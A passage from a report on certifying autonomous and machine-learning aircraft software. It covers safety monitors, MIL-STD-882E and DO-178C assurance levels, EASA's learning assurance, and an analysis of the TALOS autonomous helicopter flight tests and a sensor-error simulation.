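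The system protects only against collisions with the ground, and it depends on accurate navigation and terrain data. A position error could make it compare the flight path with the wrong hillside, and it can't avoid a new tower that is missing from its database. Avoiding other aircraft requires a separate system. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes that system and a version that combines the two.

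Auto GCAS protects an aircraft that already has a qualified pilot. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths in which the pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. If a system catches 98% of dangerous dives and pilots get into one every 200,000 flight hours, one crash remains every 10 million hours. If a neural network got into a dangerous dive every 1,000 hours, the same protection would leave one crash every 50,000 hours. A developer can't cite the safety record of Auto GCAS as evidence for a new complex function without also showing how often that function would need the system to intervene.

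The Air Force also had to learn how often its pilots got into trouble. Shapiro writes that the system worked by the early 1990s, but the programme stopped because of how analysts had interpreted the accident data. In 2003, Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis left out flying hours, without which nobody could calculate accident rates. Adding them showed that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from neither combat nor mechanical failure, and the accident rates became the strongest argument for the monitor.

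### When there is no safe fallback

Pulling up works well for Auto GCAS because the air above is usually empty. An aircraft refuelling beneath a tanker, low over mountains, can't safely do that. Its ground collision monitor might command a climb while the monitor that keeps it clear of the tanker blocks one.

*Airplane Certification and its Effects on Digital Safety System Design* recommends that each safety system handle only one piloting function, because the work of checking a system grows exponentially with its complexity. This keeps each safety system simple, but something still has to choose between them when they disagree. ASTM requires an "arbitrator" to do this and suggests that it could choose the lowest-risk response. Fenn and colleagues warn that this decision logic may become as hard to certify as the function it is supposed to protect if the choice involves much uncertainty.

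Sometimes no available response protects both aircraft. Backing away protects the tanker, but a receiver over the ocean may have 20 minutes of fuel left and be 40 minutes from the nearest airfield. That receiver was outside the recoverable set before the approach began, so no monitor can guarantee its safety. The authority could require every receiver to start refuelling while it still has enough fuel to divert, but this would rule out some of the long flights for which tankers are most useful. Otherwise, an official has to accept the risk of losing the receiver if it fails to refuel.

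### Safe flights with bad decisions

An aircraft can stay within every limit and still make a poor decision. A receiver might refuel flawlessly when another aircraft needed the fuel more urgently, or a rescue helicopter might land gently in a field across a river from the casualties. The monitor would not intervene in either case.

For a flight clearance, this is partly acceptable, because NAVAIR doesn't guarantee that a system it clears will perform its mission. The commander who sends the aircraft has to judge whether its decisions are good enough, and will need other evidence to do so. But some bad decisions become dangerous gradually. A helicopter could stay within its wind and slope limits while rejecting one field after another, until it no longer had enough fuel to reach a safe place to land. The landing protocol prevents this by checking the fuel before each new search, and the monitor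 needs a similar limit in case the software fails to follow the protocol.

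## Setting the standard of proof for the software

No developer can test a large program in every situation, so safety standards specify a level of rigour, which is the amount of analysis and testing the developer must do before an authority will rely on the program. Engineers set the level according to the harm the program could do if it went wrong. Software that could crash the aircraft needs a great deal of this work, but software that only records fuel use for accounting needs little. The level also depends on whether somebody could intervene, so removing the pilot often raises it. Neural networks add a separate difficulty, because a developer can do all the prescribed work on one and still learn very little about how it will behave.

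### How the US military grades software

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (May 2012) is the standard for system safety across the US services. Under it, engineers list a system's hazards and place each possible mishap in one of four severity categories.

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
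| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury that costs no working days | Under $100,000 |

A mishap falls into a category if it meets the criterion in either column or causes a given degree of environmental damage. Taking the crew out of an expensive aircraft therefore doesn't lower the category. If a $15 million uncrewed helicopter crashes in an empty desert, the loss is catastrophic even though nobody is hurt.

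For hardware, engineers combine the severity of a mishap with an estimate of how often it will happen. The standard doesn't rely on that estimate for software, because a developer usually writes a program for one application and has no history of failures to count. Instead, engineers assign the software to one of five control categories, based on how much control it has and what could stop it. The category and the severity together determine a software criticality index from 1, the most demanding, to 5.

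| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: no planned means of stepping in to prevent the mishap | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: an independent safeguard or an operator has time to act | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: something else has to complete the command, and several independent safeguards cover each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
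| 4. Influential: the software informs an operator, who need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An index of 4 requires tests aimed specifically at safety. At 3, those tests must be in depth, and the developer must also analyse the requirements and the architecture. An index of 2 adds analysis of the design, and an index of 1 adds analysis of the code.

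In this table, "autonomous" means only that the software's action has no safeguard. A simple program that shuts a fuel valve by a fixed rule belongs in category 1 if nothing could reopen the valve in time. An official therefore can't tell from the category whether the software exercises judgement or how good that judgement is.

The current version of the standard is Change 1, listed in a standards catalogue as the US Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). According to a Pentagon briefing, *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), the change met commitments in the department's plan to reduce civilian harm. A technical group had also found 62 gaps in the standard, but there would be an edition F only if a joint working group recommended it and a higher council approved. In May 2026, the US Air Force's local rules for its Arnold test complex in Tennessee, *The Department of the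 Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), still used Change 1 and referred to the same five control categories.

### One landing, with and without an operator

Suppose an uncrewed $6 million cargo helicopter chooses its own landing sites, and its unit keeps everybody well away from them. One hazard is that the software accepts too steep a slope and the helicopter rolls over. Nobody would be hurt, but the unit could lose the helicopter, so the severity is critical.

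In the first version, the helicopter hovers over its chosen site for 40 seconds and sends the operator pictures and a slope measurement from a separate sensor. If the slope is over the limit, the operator must order a climb. The data link, the operator and the helicopter together need 15 seconds to respond. The intervention is planned and there is time for it, so the software is in category 2 and its index is 2. The developer must analyse the requirements, the architecture and the design, and run in-depth safety tests.

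In the second version, the same helicopter runs the same software with no operator and no other safeguard. A mistake that an operator could have caught now ends in an accident, so the software moves to category 1 and its index becomes 1. The developer therefore also has to analyse the code.

Software can fall into category 1 rather than category 2 even with an operator on duty. If the helicopter skipped the hover and touched down five seconds after sending the first usable picture, for example, the operator could not respond in time. For software that prompts an operator to act, the 2012 text assumes that "the time available does not exceed the time required". The "not" is presumably a mistake, since it would mean that the operator never has time to spare.

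The increase is larger if the operator started with more control. Suppose that the helicopter could not descend until the operator approved the site, and that several independent sensors checked the slope. The software would then be in category 3 with an index of 3, and removing all these protections would add both the design analysis and the code analysis.

With troops at the landing site, the severity is catastrophic, and categories 1 and 2 both give an index of 1, so removing the operator adds no tasks. This is defensible if it means that the standard gives operators little credit when lives are at stake. But the standard then requires the same work for a helicopter with a careful operator as for one with nobody watching, although the second is probably more dangerous. An authority that wants more evidence for the second helicopter will have to ask for it separately.

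The Arnold rules give a reason to be cautious about operators. They put the probability of human error in safety-critical work at between 0.001 and 0.1. A hazard analysis that relies on a person's action as a main protection can't rate the mishap as less likely than "occasional", the third of the standard's six probability levels. In the earlier calculation for airliners, crews could get no more than one response in 10,000 wrong, and even the lowest error rate in the Arnold range is ten times that. The rules are for wind tunnels and engine test cells, so the figures may not suit a flight crew, but they at least explicitly limit how much an analyst can assume.

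### Civil failure classes and DO-178C

The civil system also starts from the harm a failure could cause. DO-178C, RTCA's 2011 standard for airborne software, assigns an assurance level to each failure class in the FAA's guidance for airliners.

| Failure class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
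| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, or a significant loss of safety margin | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly more work or slightly less margin | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | None | None | E | 0 |

An objective is a result the developer must demonstrate, for example that the code matches the design. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must check more of these results.

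Costello and Adams explain that engineers assign failure probabilities to hardware and assurance levels to software. A chip can fail at random after years of good service, whereas ordinary software either contains a particular mistake or doesn't. Level A means that the developer has looked for mistakes as thoroughly as the industry knows how. The table is easy to misread as a claim that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours, but nobody has measured that or could measure it.

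DO-178C has no equivalent of the control categories, so engineers account for the pilot earlier, when they classify the failure. In the 737 MAX assessment, Boeing classified a failure that could have destroyed the aircraft as only "major" because it assumed that the pilots would deal with it. Software that can cause a major failure needs level C. With no pilot, the same failure would be catastrophic and the software would need level A. Removing the pilot can therefore tighten the software requirements more under the civil system than under the military one, but only if the engineers notice that their classification depended on a pilot.

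### When the evidence falls short

Under MIL-STD-882E, a programme can leave out required software tasks if it records the gap as a risk. Missing work at index 1 counts as a High risk, at 2 as Serious, at 3 as Medium and at 4 as Low. The programme manager must then document the decision either to pay for the work or to prepare a formal risk assessment so that the appropriate authority can accept the risk.

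Costello and Adams note that civil certification has no such arrangement. The FAA can write special conditions for a novel design or accept another method that is equally safe, but the applicant must still comply with those, and no official can sign off on a requirement that hasn't been met.

The military arrangement lets a service fly an aircraft before all the evidence is in. But a "High" risk label means only that some of the work hasn't been done, so the official who accepts the risk can't tell from it whether the software will cause an accident every month or never.

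For ordinary software, the manager can choose to pay for the missing analysis. With a neural network, the programme could pay for a full analysis of the code and still not know whether the network recognises a power line. If a service therefore accepts a High risk for every network, the label no longer distinguishes a carefully trained network from a poor one.

### Why testing the code says little about a network

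*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes machine learning as producing functions "inferred from data rather than hard-coded from requirements". Conventional verification depends on requirements. Engineers trace each requirement to a piece of design and then to lines of code, and they derive tests from the requirements. They also measure coverage, the share of the code that those tests exercise, because untested code may do something that no requirement called for.

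DO-178C demands more coverage at higher levels. At level C, the tests must run every statement. Level B adds that every decision must go both ways, and level A adds that each condition must be shown to change the outcome by itself. Take a rule that sounds a warning if the aircraft is below 200 feet and its wheels are up. At level A, three tests are enough:

| Below 200 feet? | Wheels up? | Warning |
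|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No |

Comparing the first test with each of the others shows that both conditions matter. If a programmer had forgotten to check the wheels, the third test would reveal it.

A typical layer of a neural network calculates

$$h = \max(0,\; Wx + b),$$

where $x$ is the input to the layer and $W$ and $b$ are weights set in training. The program multiplies, adds, replaces negative results with zero and passes the answer to the next layer. One picture of an empty sky will normally run every line of this code and produce both positive and negative results, so a single test can achieve full coverage.

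If somebody replaced all the trained weights with random numbers, the code would be the same and the coverage would still be 100%, but the network could no longer find a power line, because everything it had learned was in the weights. Since both networks get the same score, coverage is not evidence that either of them works. It still helps engineers find mistakes in the arithmetic, which is a reason to keep measuring it.

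The SAE International and EUROCAE committee behind the planned standard for machine learning identifies the same gap. Its 2025 briefing says that existing rules assume that people design software for other people to read and that engineers can trace the source code to its functional requirements. A detailed design produced by training has neither property. The US Air Force's 2022 advisory similarly says that learned functions typically do not meet all of its verification expectations for software. A programme that uses one for a safety-critical task may therefore need a special architecture and tailored criteria.

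Some problems arise before the software is trained, when its requirements are set. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss et al., 2020), a report on three workshops, calls the lack of clear requirements for new kinds of autonomous system a significant bottleneck for verification. For example, "detect wires" is too vague to test. A usable requirement would state the thickness of the wire, its distance, the lighting conditions and the share of wires the software may miss.

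Ordinary software requirements don't include a figure like that last one. If the warning doesn't sound at 150 feet with the wheels up, the software has a defect that a programmer can remove, but a network that misses one wire in 5,000 may be working as its developers expected. The committee's briefing describes safety in machine learning as performance at agreed thresholds, with some error accepted. An authority that approves a network on this basis has to decide how much error is acceptable, which DO-178C never required for code.

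### Learning assurance, step by step

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), Europe's civil regulator, is trying to supply the missing evidence through learning assurance, which applies to the data and training much of the scrutiny that conventional methods apply to code. Costello and Adams, following EASA, say it aims to provide confidence that the function works as intended, that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network's performance will carry over to new data.

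EASA first set out the process in 2020 with Daedalean, a Swiss company that was developing vision systems for aircraft. Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA's diagram is a W because the developer does this twice, first for the trained network and then for the version that runs on the aircraft. For a network that looks for wires at a landing site, the steps would be roughly these:

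1. Requirements. The developer specifies what the network must detect and the conditions in which it has to work, for example wires at least 8 mm thick, from 50 to 150 metres away, in daylight without fog.
2. Data management. The developer collects and labels pictures that represent all those conditions and divides them into three sets, one for training, one for comparing versions of the network and one for the final test.
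3. Planning the learning. Before training starts, engineers choose the type of network, the training method and the measure of success.
4. Training. The training program adjusts the weights on the first set of pictures, and engineers use the second to choose between versions.
5. Verification of the learning. Engineers run the frozen network on the test set, which it has never seen, and check whether its mistakes have something in common, such as a background of trees. This completes the first V.
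6. Implementation. The developer converts the network to run on the aircraft's own processor. This often means rounding the weights to save memory and time.
7. Verification on the aircraft's hardware. Engineers repeat the tests, because the conversion may have changed some answers. If the network reports a wire at any score above 0.5, rounding could turn a score of 0.503 into 0.497, and the wire would go unreported.
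8. Independent check of data and learning. People who did not do the work confirm that the pictures were complete, correctly labelled and properly separated.
9. Verification of the requirements. Engineers show that the finished function, including the ordinary software around the network, does what the first step demanded.

The second half draws on existing methods. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), which describes a processor design for running neural networks, expects that developers will have to prove that converting a trained network preserves its behavior. The processor's designers are therefore working to DO-178C and its counterpart for electronic hardware, DO-254.

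The independent check matters because consecutive frames from one video can end up in both the training set and the test set. The network is then tested partly on images almost identical to those it was trained on. It will score well, and reviewers will not find the reason in its code.

Like Costello's eight steps, the process can't make up for a hazard that is missing from the requirements. If nobody thought of ice-covered wires, the test set won't contain any. But the process requires somebody to write down the conditions, which gives an expert a chance to notice the omission.

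The amount of test data required is also a problem. Suppose that the helicopter makes one landing per flight hour, that one site in 20 has a wire across it, and that a missed wire always causes a crash. If the network misses a fraction $p$ of wires, the crash rate per hour is $p/20$. To keep this below one in a billion, $p$ can't exceed one in 50 million. By the earlier rule of thumb, in which $n$ successes without a failure support a failure rate of about $3/n$, the network would have to detect the wires in about 150 million pictures without a miss. The pictures would also have to be independent, so a hundred frames from one approach would count for little more than one.

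A set of 15,000 pictures would be enough if missing a wire counted only as a major failure, for which the limit is one in 100,000. That is a large but feasible collection, which helps explain why the people writing the rules have started with the less dangerous functions.

### What the new rules cover so far

EASA's guidance on machine learning consists of non-binding concept papers. The second issue, from March 2024, covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that work in partnership with one (Level 2). It excludes learning in flight and leaves Level 3, in which the system acts with little or no human supervision, for later. In November 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications for AI trustworthiness in notice NPA 2025-07, again for Levels 1 and 2. The notice is a consultation draft and has no force unless EASA adopts the result. A helicopter that chooses its landing site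 unsupervised would be at Level 3, which neither document covers.

The joint standard from SAE (as ARP6983) and its European counterpart, EUROCAE (as ED-324), is not in force either. SAE's first ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September. The committee was aiming for publication in June 2026, but its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* expects the published standard to become a recognised way of complying with EASA's rules.

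The 2025 draft covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and ground-based air traffic systems. It applies only to supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. The network must stay fixed once it is in service, so it cannot learn in flight. A later edition is meant to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. EUROCAE expects to finish a first study of reinforcement learning in June 2027.

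The draft applies only up to level C, though it doesn't exclude autonomy by name. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, a developer still has to do the hazard assessment and can't use the standard if the result calls for a higher level. On an airliner, this rules out any learned function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic, unless something else in the design reduces the level it needs. FAA guidance has accepted level C for the smallest single-engined aeroplanes even where a failure would be catastrophic, but that wouldn't help a large military helicopter.

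The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan and sets no requirements for applicants. It distinguishes "learned" systems, which stop changing before flight, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use, and proposes to gain experience gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. It doesn't prohibit learning in flight or a high degree of autonomy, but it offers no method for certifying either. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify these technologies with confidence.

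None of these civil documents binds a military authority, which can borrow from them or write its own. The 2012 text of MIL-STD-882E has no guidance on machine learning, but the Pentagon has begun teaching some. A course outlined in DeLuca and Vega (2024), *Workforce Development*, includes level-of-rigour tasks for AI and a separate criticality index for machine learning. A programme office could use these to ask a contractor for better evidence than code coverage, without waiting for a new edition of the standard.

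### Holding only the monitor to the highest level

Since nobody can yet show that a network meets level A, many engineers prefer to build a safety monitor to that level and use it to constrain the network. Costello and Adams recommend this approach and note that the monitor usually counts as safety-critical itself. MIL-STD-882E also gives the approach some support, since it ranks engineered safeguards above warnings to people, and procedures and training last.

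The civil guideline for developing aircraft systems, now in its ARP4754B edition, turns the idea into a rule. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) gives further advice on the guideline. If a catastrophe can happen only when two independent functions both go wrong, the developer may build one to level A and the other to the level its own failures would require, but no lower than C. A level A monitor could therefore protect a level C network, which is just within the limit of the draft ED-324.

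This works quite well for the refuelling aircraft. With the monitor enforcing the distance to the tanker, a network error should cause, at worst, a missed connection or a damaged hose, which engineers might reasonably class as major. The network would then need level C, and the developer could use the new standard once it is published.

The wire detector has no such independent backup. One mistake by one function is enough to cause a crash, so the rule allows no reduction and the network needs level A, even if the design is called "run-time assurance".

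A developer could add a second wire detector that works differently, such as a laser scanner with conventional software. If the network misses 2% of wires and the scanner misses 5%, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one wire in 1,000. But thin wires are hard for both to detect. If the scanner misses half of the wires that the network misses, both will miss one wire in 100, ten times as many. The developer has to measure this overlap on real wires, because two detectors can miss the same wires even if they have separate hardware and were written by separate programmers.

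The military matrix gives less credit for a monitor than the civil rule does. A network with an independent safeguard is in category 2, and where lives are at stake its index is 1, the same as with no safeguard. To get the less strict index of 2, the developer would have to argue for category 3 by showing that the network's command takes effect only when the monitor's switch passes it and that several independent safeguards cover each hazard. Category 3 requires a "control entity" to complete the command, and it is unclear from the standard's definitions whether a switch qualifies. The service could also approve a tailored matrix.

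It therefore makes sense to hold only the monitor to the highest level for hazards it can detect without the network's help. The developer should justify this for each hazard on the list, since a monitor that fully protects the tanker may do nothing about a wire. Where no independent check is possible, a military programme can restrict the helicopter to sites already surveyed for wires or ask an official to accept a High risk, but a civil applicant can only restrict the sites.

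## Testing in simulation and in flight

Engineers can analyse decision software thoroughly and still not know what it will choose when it encounters a real field with bushes. Test teams usually use simulation to look for the riskiest conditions, then fly developmental tests and finally operational tests. These flights are much better at exposing frequent mistakes than at showing that a dangerous mistake is rare.

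### Developmental and operational tests

A developmental test checks whether an aircraft meets its specification. Costello, Jewell and Xu, in *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, give the example of a requirement to reach 300 knots in level flight at 10,000 feet. Trained test pilots fly the aircraft under controlled conditions, and the result is normally a clear pass or fail.

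In an operational test, ordinary fleet crews use the aircraft for its mission in realistic conditions, for instance by joining several other aircraft in a strike on a defended target. The result depends mostly on the test team's judgement. An aircraft can meet the terms of its contract and still be unsuitable for the mission, which is one reason US law requires only the operational test.

Developmental and operational tests both change when software replaces the pilot. Developmental testers can no longer just ask for a speed and a height. To test a decision, they have to set up a scene with a known right answer, such as a field where boxes leave only some spots clear. In an operational test, no fleet pilot uses the system, so the team has to compare the software's choices with those of a qualified pilot. This pilot is usually the safety pilot aboard the aircraft, who can take control from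 the system.

Navy testers also grade the faults they find. A part 3 deficiency is a nuisance. A part 2 deficiency needs a person to work around it, perhaps by pressing extra buttons. A part 1 deficiency stops the mission or could cause an accident. Without a pilot to work around it, a part 2 deficiency may well become a part 1, so testers can't carry the old grades over to an autonomous aircraft.

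### The helicopter and its test programme

In 2017, Aurora Flight Sciences built decision software called the Tactical Aerial Logistics System (TALOS) for the Office of Naval Research's Autonomous Aerial Cargo/Utility System (AACUS) programme. The company installed it on a modified UH-1 helicopter. When Marines requested supplies, the helicopter was supposed to fly to them, choose a landing spot nearby and land.

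The Navy had no approved process for certifying such a system. The helicopter flew under an FAA experimental certificate, on condition that a qualified helicopter aircraft commander was on board. The same test pilot served as commander on all the flights described here. He monitored the software's decisions and was responsible for each flight's safety.

TALOS mapped the ground with a laser scanner and estimated the wind by comparing the helicopter's track with its control inputs. The map and wind estimate covered the size, slope, wind and escape-route items of SWEEP, the Navy's landing-zone check, but the team didn't evaluate elevation or power. The limits were stricter than the helicopter needed. TALOS accepted slopes up to about 3 degrees, but a UH-1 can land on a 6-degree slope. It also kept 20 metres from any obstacle, although the rotor reaches only about 7.4 metres from its hub.

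Costello and colleagues analysed 21 flights, treating six scripted flights at Quantico, Virginia, as developmental tests and 15 flights with Marines in California as operational tests. They also chose the pass mark for the developmental tests, which was at least 25 autonomous landings with none aborted by the safety pilot for breaking a requirement. Their analysis is therefore a trial of the test method, not an official judgement of the helicopter.

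### Scripted landings at Quantico

The team put plastic equipment cases in known places and checked whether TALOS picked a spot that was large enough, clear and level. For the "fouled zone" test, someone drove a golf cart into the landing zone as the helicopter approached. TALOS detected the cart, broke off the approach and flew its escape route to a holding point.

| Flight | Size | Obstructions | Slope | Fouled zone | Landings | Aborted |
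|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2017 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 7 | 0 |
| 12 December 2017 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 6 | 0 |
| 13 December 2017 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 5 | 0 |
| 22 January 2018 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 3 | 0 |
| 23 January 2018 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not applicable | 7 | 0 |
| 24 January 2018 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 5 | 0 |

That makes 23 passes, no fails and 33 landings, well above the pass mark. But the flight reports also describe problems. On 11 December, TALOS picked one landing spot too close to a road and another too close to people on the ground. Both spots met every requirement, and TALOS stopped searching as soon as it found one that did. The safety pilot disengaged the software and chose better spots. On 12 December, the helicopter strayed outside its planned escape route because the software had planned a path that didn't match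 how the helicopter could manoeuvre.

Costello and colleagues graded both problems as part 2 deficiencies. They graded two others as part 3: uneven touchdowns as the cargo load changed, and inconsistent landings in gusty wind. On this evidence, they recommended moving on to operational tests.

### Bushes, sandbags and dust

In spring 2018, the Marines included the helicopter in a large exercise at Twentynine Palms, in the California desert. They chose the landing zones themselves, and nobody had cleared the brush. The safety pilot now recorded whether he agreed with the software's choices.

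| Flights | Agreed on size | Agreed on slope | Agreed it was clear | Agreed on the spot | Landings | Aborted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 flights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 39 | 0 |
| 14 May | Yes | Yes | No | No | 6 | 0 |
| 22 May | No | Yes | No | Not applicable | 2 | 0 |

The landings in the published table add up to 47, though the text gives 46. TALOS also broke off approaches on three of the flights, and the pilot agreed with how it did so each time.

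On the first flight, on 29 April, TALOS assessed four zones and found a place to land in only two. The pilot thought he could have landed at a site that TALOS rejected, though it would have taken judgement and close coordination with the crew. The table still shows agreement throughout for that day, apparently because it covers only the sites that TALOS accepted.

On 14 May, Marines at a dirt runway laid out sandbags to show the pilot where to land, which is standard practice. TALOS classified the sandbags as an obstruction and chose another landing spot. The safety pilot took over and landed on the runway, where the helicopter could refuel. On a later flight, Marines needed water, and TALOS had trouble finding a landing spot among the foliage, so the pilot again had to land manually.

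The dust was less of a problem than the developers had feared. A helicopter landing in the desert can raise a "brownout", a cloud so thick that the crew can't see the ground. Aurora and the Office of Naval Research worried that the laser wouldn't penetrate it and that TALOS would abandon good landings. On 15 May, TALOS landed in what the pilot considered a full brownout, which is hard for people to do. But this result came from a few landings in one desert, and another kind of dust might scatter the laser light differently.

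Most of the trouble came from one requirement, which led Aurora's software to count anything 11 inches high as a large obstacle and rule out the area around it. Many of these obstacles were tumbleweeds or small shrubs that an experienced pilot would have ignored. Raising the limit to 20 inches would have opened up more of the desert but would also have let the helicopter land on a 15-inch tree stump. The software needed to identify objects as well as measure their height.

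### Two encounters with trees

The most serious failures happened outside the landing phase, so they appear in neither table. Costello describes two. On 12 December 2017, the helicopter took off from a simulated base at Quantico on a path close to some treetops because the software had misjudged their height. The safety pilot took control, flew past them and handed control back. The next day, in front of senior officials, the helicopter passed the same place at a safe height.

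That successful demonstration didn't mean the cause was gone. On 23 January 2018, the planned route after take-off went through some trees, and according to Costello, the helicopter would have crashed if the safety pilot hadn't intervened. He disengaged the software, passed the trees and re-engaged it. The helicopter then flew itself for more than half an hour. The row for that day still shows three passes and no aborted landings.

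The laser had detected the obstacles quickly, but the software then had to add them to its height map and a separate planner had to find a route around them, which took several seconds. The delay mattered most when the helicopter turned in the hover towards its departure heading, because the trees had been outside the scanner's view until then. Costello attributes the fault to designing the parts as separate modules, with less attention to how the whole system performed.

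The team added a pause before departure to give the software time to catch up, and the problem did not recur. However, the flights at Twentynine Palms hardly tested whether the helicopter could avoid tall trees, because the desert vegetation there ranged from small shrubs to shoulder-high bushes. A pause also helps only with obstacles the scanner can detect while the helicopter is waiting.

### What the verdict rests on

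Costello and two colleagues showed the operational results to senior naval officers who qualify aircraft commanders. The officers all agreed that the system, as tested, couldn't make decisions reserved for qualified pilots. The researchers concluded that the system was unsuitable for the landing mission and that NAVAIR would not have cleared it.

They attribute the result to a lack of judgement in conditions that nobody had anticipated or programmed for, such as compound malfunctions and changing weather. The incidents they describe mostly concern obstacles and the choice of landing spot. So the trials show quite well that TALOS applied its rules rigidly to objects its designers hadn't had in mind, but they give little evidence of how it would have coped with two failures at once.

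The verdict also combines whether a system is safe to fly with whether it will do its job, which the Navy normally decides separately. Costello and colleagues write that none of the software's decisions in California would have led to an unsafe condition. A helicopter that will not land among tumbleweeds may be useless to the Marines, but an airworthiness authority has no obvious reason to ground it as long as it keeps enough fuel to land elsewhere.

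The trees are a much better reason to refuse a clearance. Under the Navy's grades, a fault that would have caused a crash is a part 1 deficiency, which the developer should normally correct before operational testing. Costello and colleagues did not include the fault involving the trees among their four deficiencies because they were assessing only the landing. A helicopter with no pilot aboard has to take off again after landing, so an authority should count every safety takeover during the flight.

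In fairness, Aurora had built a technology demonstration that nobody intended for fleet use. Costello and colleagues also point out that flight testing in general reveals problems when they are already difficult and expensive to fix.

### Turning pilots' opinions into numbers

The safety pilot rated their confidence in the automatic system a 5 for the first encounter with trees and a 6 for the second, on a scale where lower numbers mean more confidence. The Navy uses this scale, which is modelled on the Cooper-Harper scale of handling qualities, to certify automatic carrier landing systems, and it requires a rating of 3 or better.

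According to Costello, designers in the 1920s and 1930s thought it impractical to write objective standards for something as subjective as whether an aircraft was pleasant to fly. The first specifications appeared in the 1940s. With the later Cooper-Harper scale, a test pilot reaches a numerical rating through a series of simple decisions, such as whether the aircraft is controllable and whether its deficiencies need correcting.

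| Rating | Handling qualities |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Satisfactory |
| 4 to 6 | Good enough for adequate performance, but not satisfactory |
| 7 to 9 | Poor, and adequate performance may take all the pilot's effort |
| 10 | Uncontrollable |

Engineers can then compare the ratings with measurements, such as how quickly an aircraft's nose oscillates after a disturbance. If pilots consistently give good ratings within a certain range, engineers can put that range into a specification, so later designers have a target before any pilot has flown their aircraft.

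Costello wanted something similar for situational awareness, which means perceiving what is nearby, understanding it and predicting what comes next. A pilot whose radar is getting worse may notice that the picture no longer makes sense, but an autonomous aircraft needs a stated point at which its information is too poor to act on.

### A threat in the wrong place

Costello looked for that point in AFSIM, a combat simulation managed by the Air Force Research Laboratory. In the scenario, an unarmed, uncrewed surveillance aircraft supports troops on the ground. A hostile aircraft starts 60 nautical miles away and flies straight toward it at 300 knots. At 20 miles, the surveillance aircraft has to withdraw, though it may return later. At 10 miles, it has to flee and abandon the mission.

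The aircraft tracks the threat with an infrared sensor and a radar, and its software combines their measurements into a single estimated position. Each sensor measures range and two angles, azimuth (left or right) and elevation (up or down). Costello gave each of these six measurements a typical error, or standard deviation, of 3, 5 or 7 degrees for angles and 3, 5 or 7 nautical miles for range. Trying every combination took $3^6 = 729$ runs. In each run he recorded how far the estimated position was from the true one when the threat was 20 miles away and again when it was 10 miles away.

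He then fitted an equation to the results for each distance. With the coefficients rounded, the predicted position errors in metres are

$$\hat y_{20} = -528 + 57.4a_1 + 54.1e_1 + 4.7r_1 + 54.6a_2 + 61.4e_2 - 10.2r_2,$$

$$\hat y_{10} = -442 + 49.7a_1 + 46.9e_1 - 4.6r_1 + 47.6a_2 + 53.1e_2 - 15.6r_2,$$

where $a$, $e$ and $r$ are the typical errors in azimuth, elevation and range, with 1 for the infrared sensor and 2 for the radar. The equations account for about 82% of the variation between runs. An extra degree of error in any angle moves the estimated position by roughly another 50 or 60 metres, while errors in range make little difference.

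Four senior naval officers with experience of such withdrawals helped to set the limits. The position was good enough to act on if the error was under 800 metres at 20 miles and under 400 metres at 10 miles. At 300 knots, the threat covers 800 metres in about five seconds and 400 metres in about two and a half. Costello lowered the limits to 727 and 363 metres to allow for a 10% error in the equations. If all six typical errors are 5, for example, the predicted position error is 582 metres at 20 miles and 443 metres at 10 miles, so the aircraft could rely on its sensors for the decision at 20 miles but not for the one at 10.

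To check the equations, Costello ran 25 more simulations with randomly chosen errors between 3 and 7. The predictions were wrong by an average of 6.24% at 20 miles and 9.31% at 10 miles, and by about 20% and 30% in the worst cases. The published predictions for 20 miles match a calculation that adds $r_1$ to its coefficient instead of multiplying them, and correcting this raises the average error at that distance to about 7.5%.

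An average below 10% doesn't justify a 10% allowance, because some individual predictions miss by much more. A more useful check is whether the rule sorted the 25 runs correctly. Applying the published equations and the reduced limits gives the following results:

| Decision point | Good positions accepted | Poor positions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 miles | 21 of 22 | 3 of 3 |
| 10 miles | 8 of 15 | 10 of 10 |

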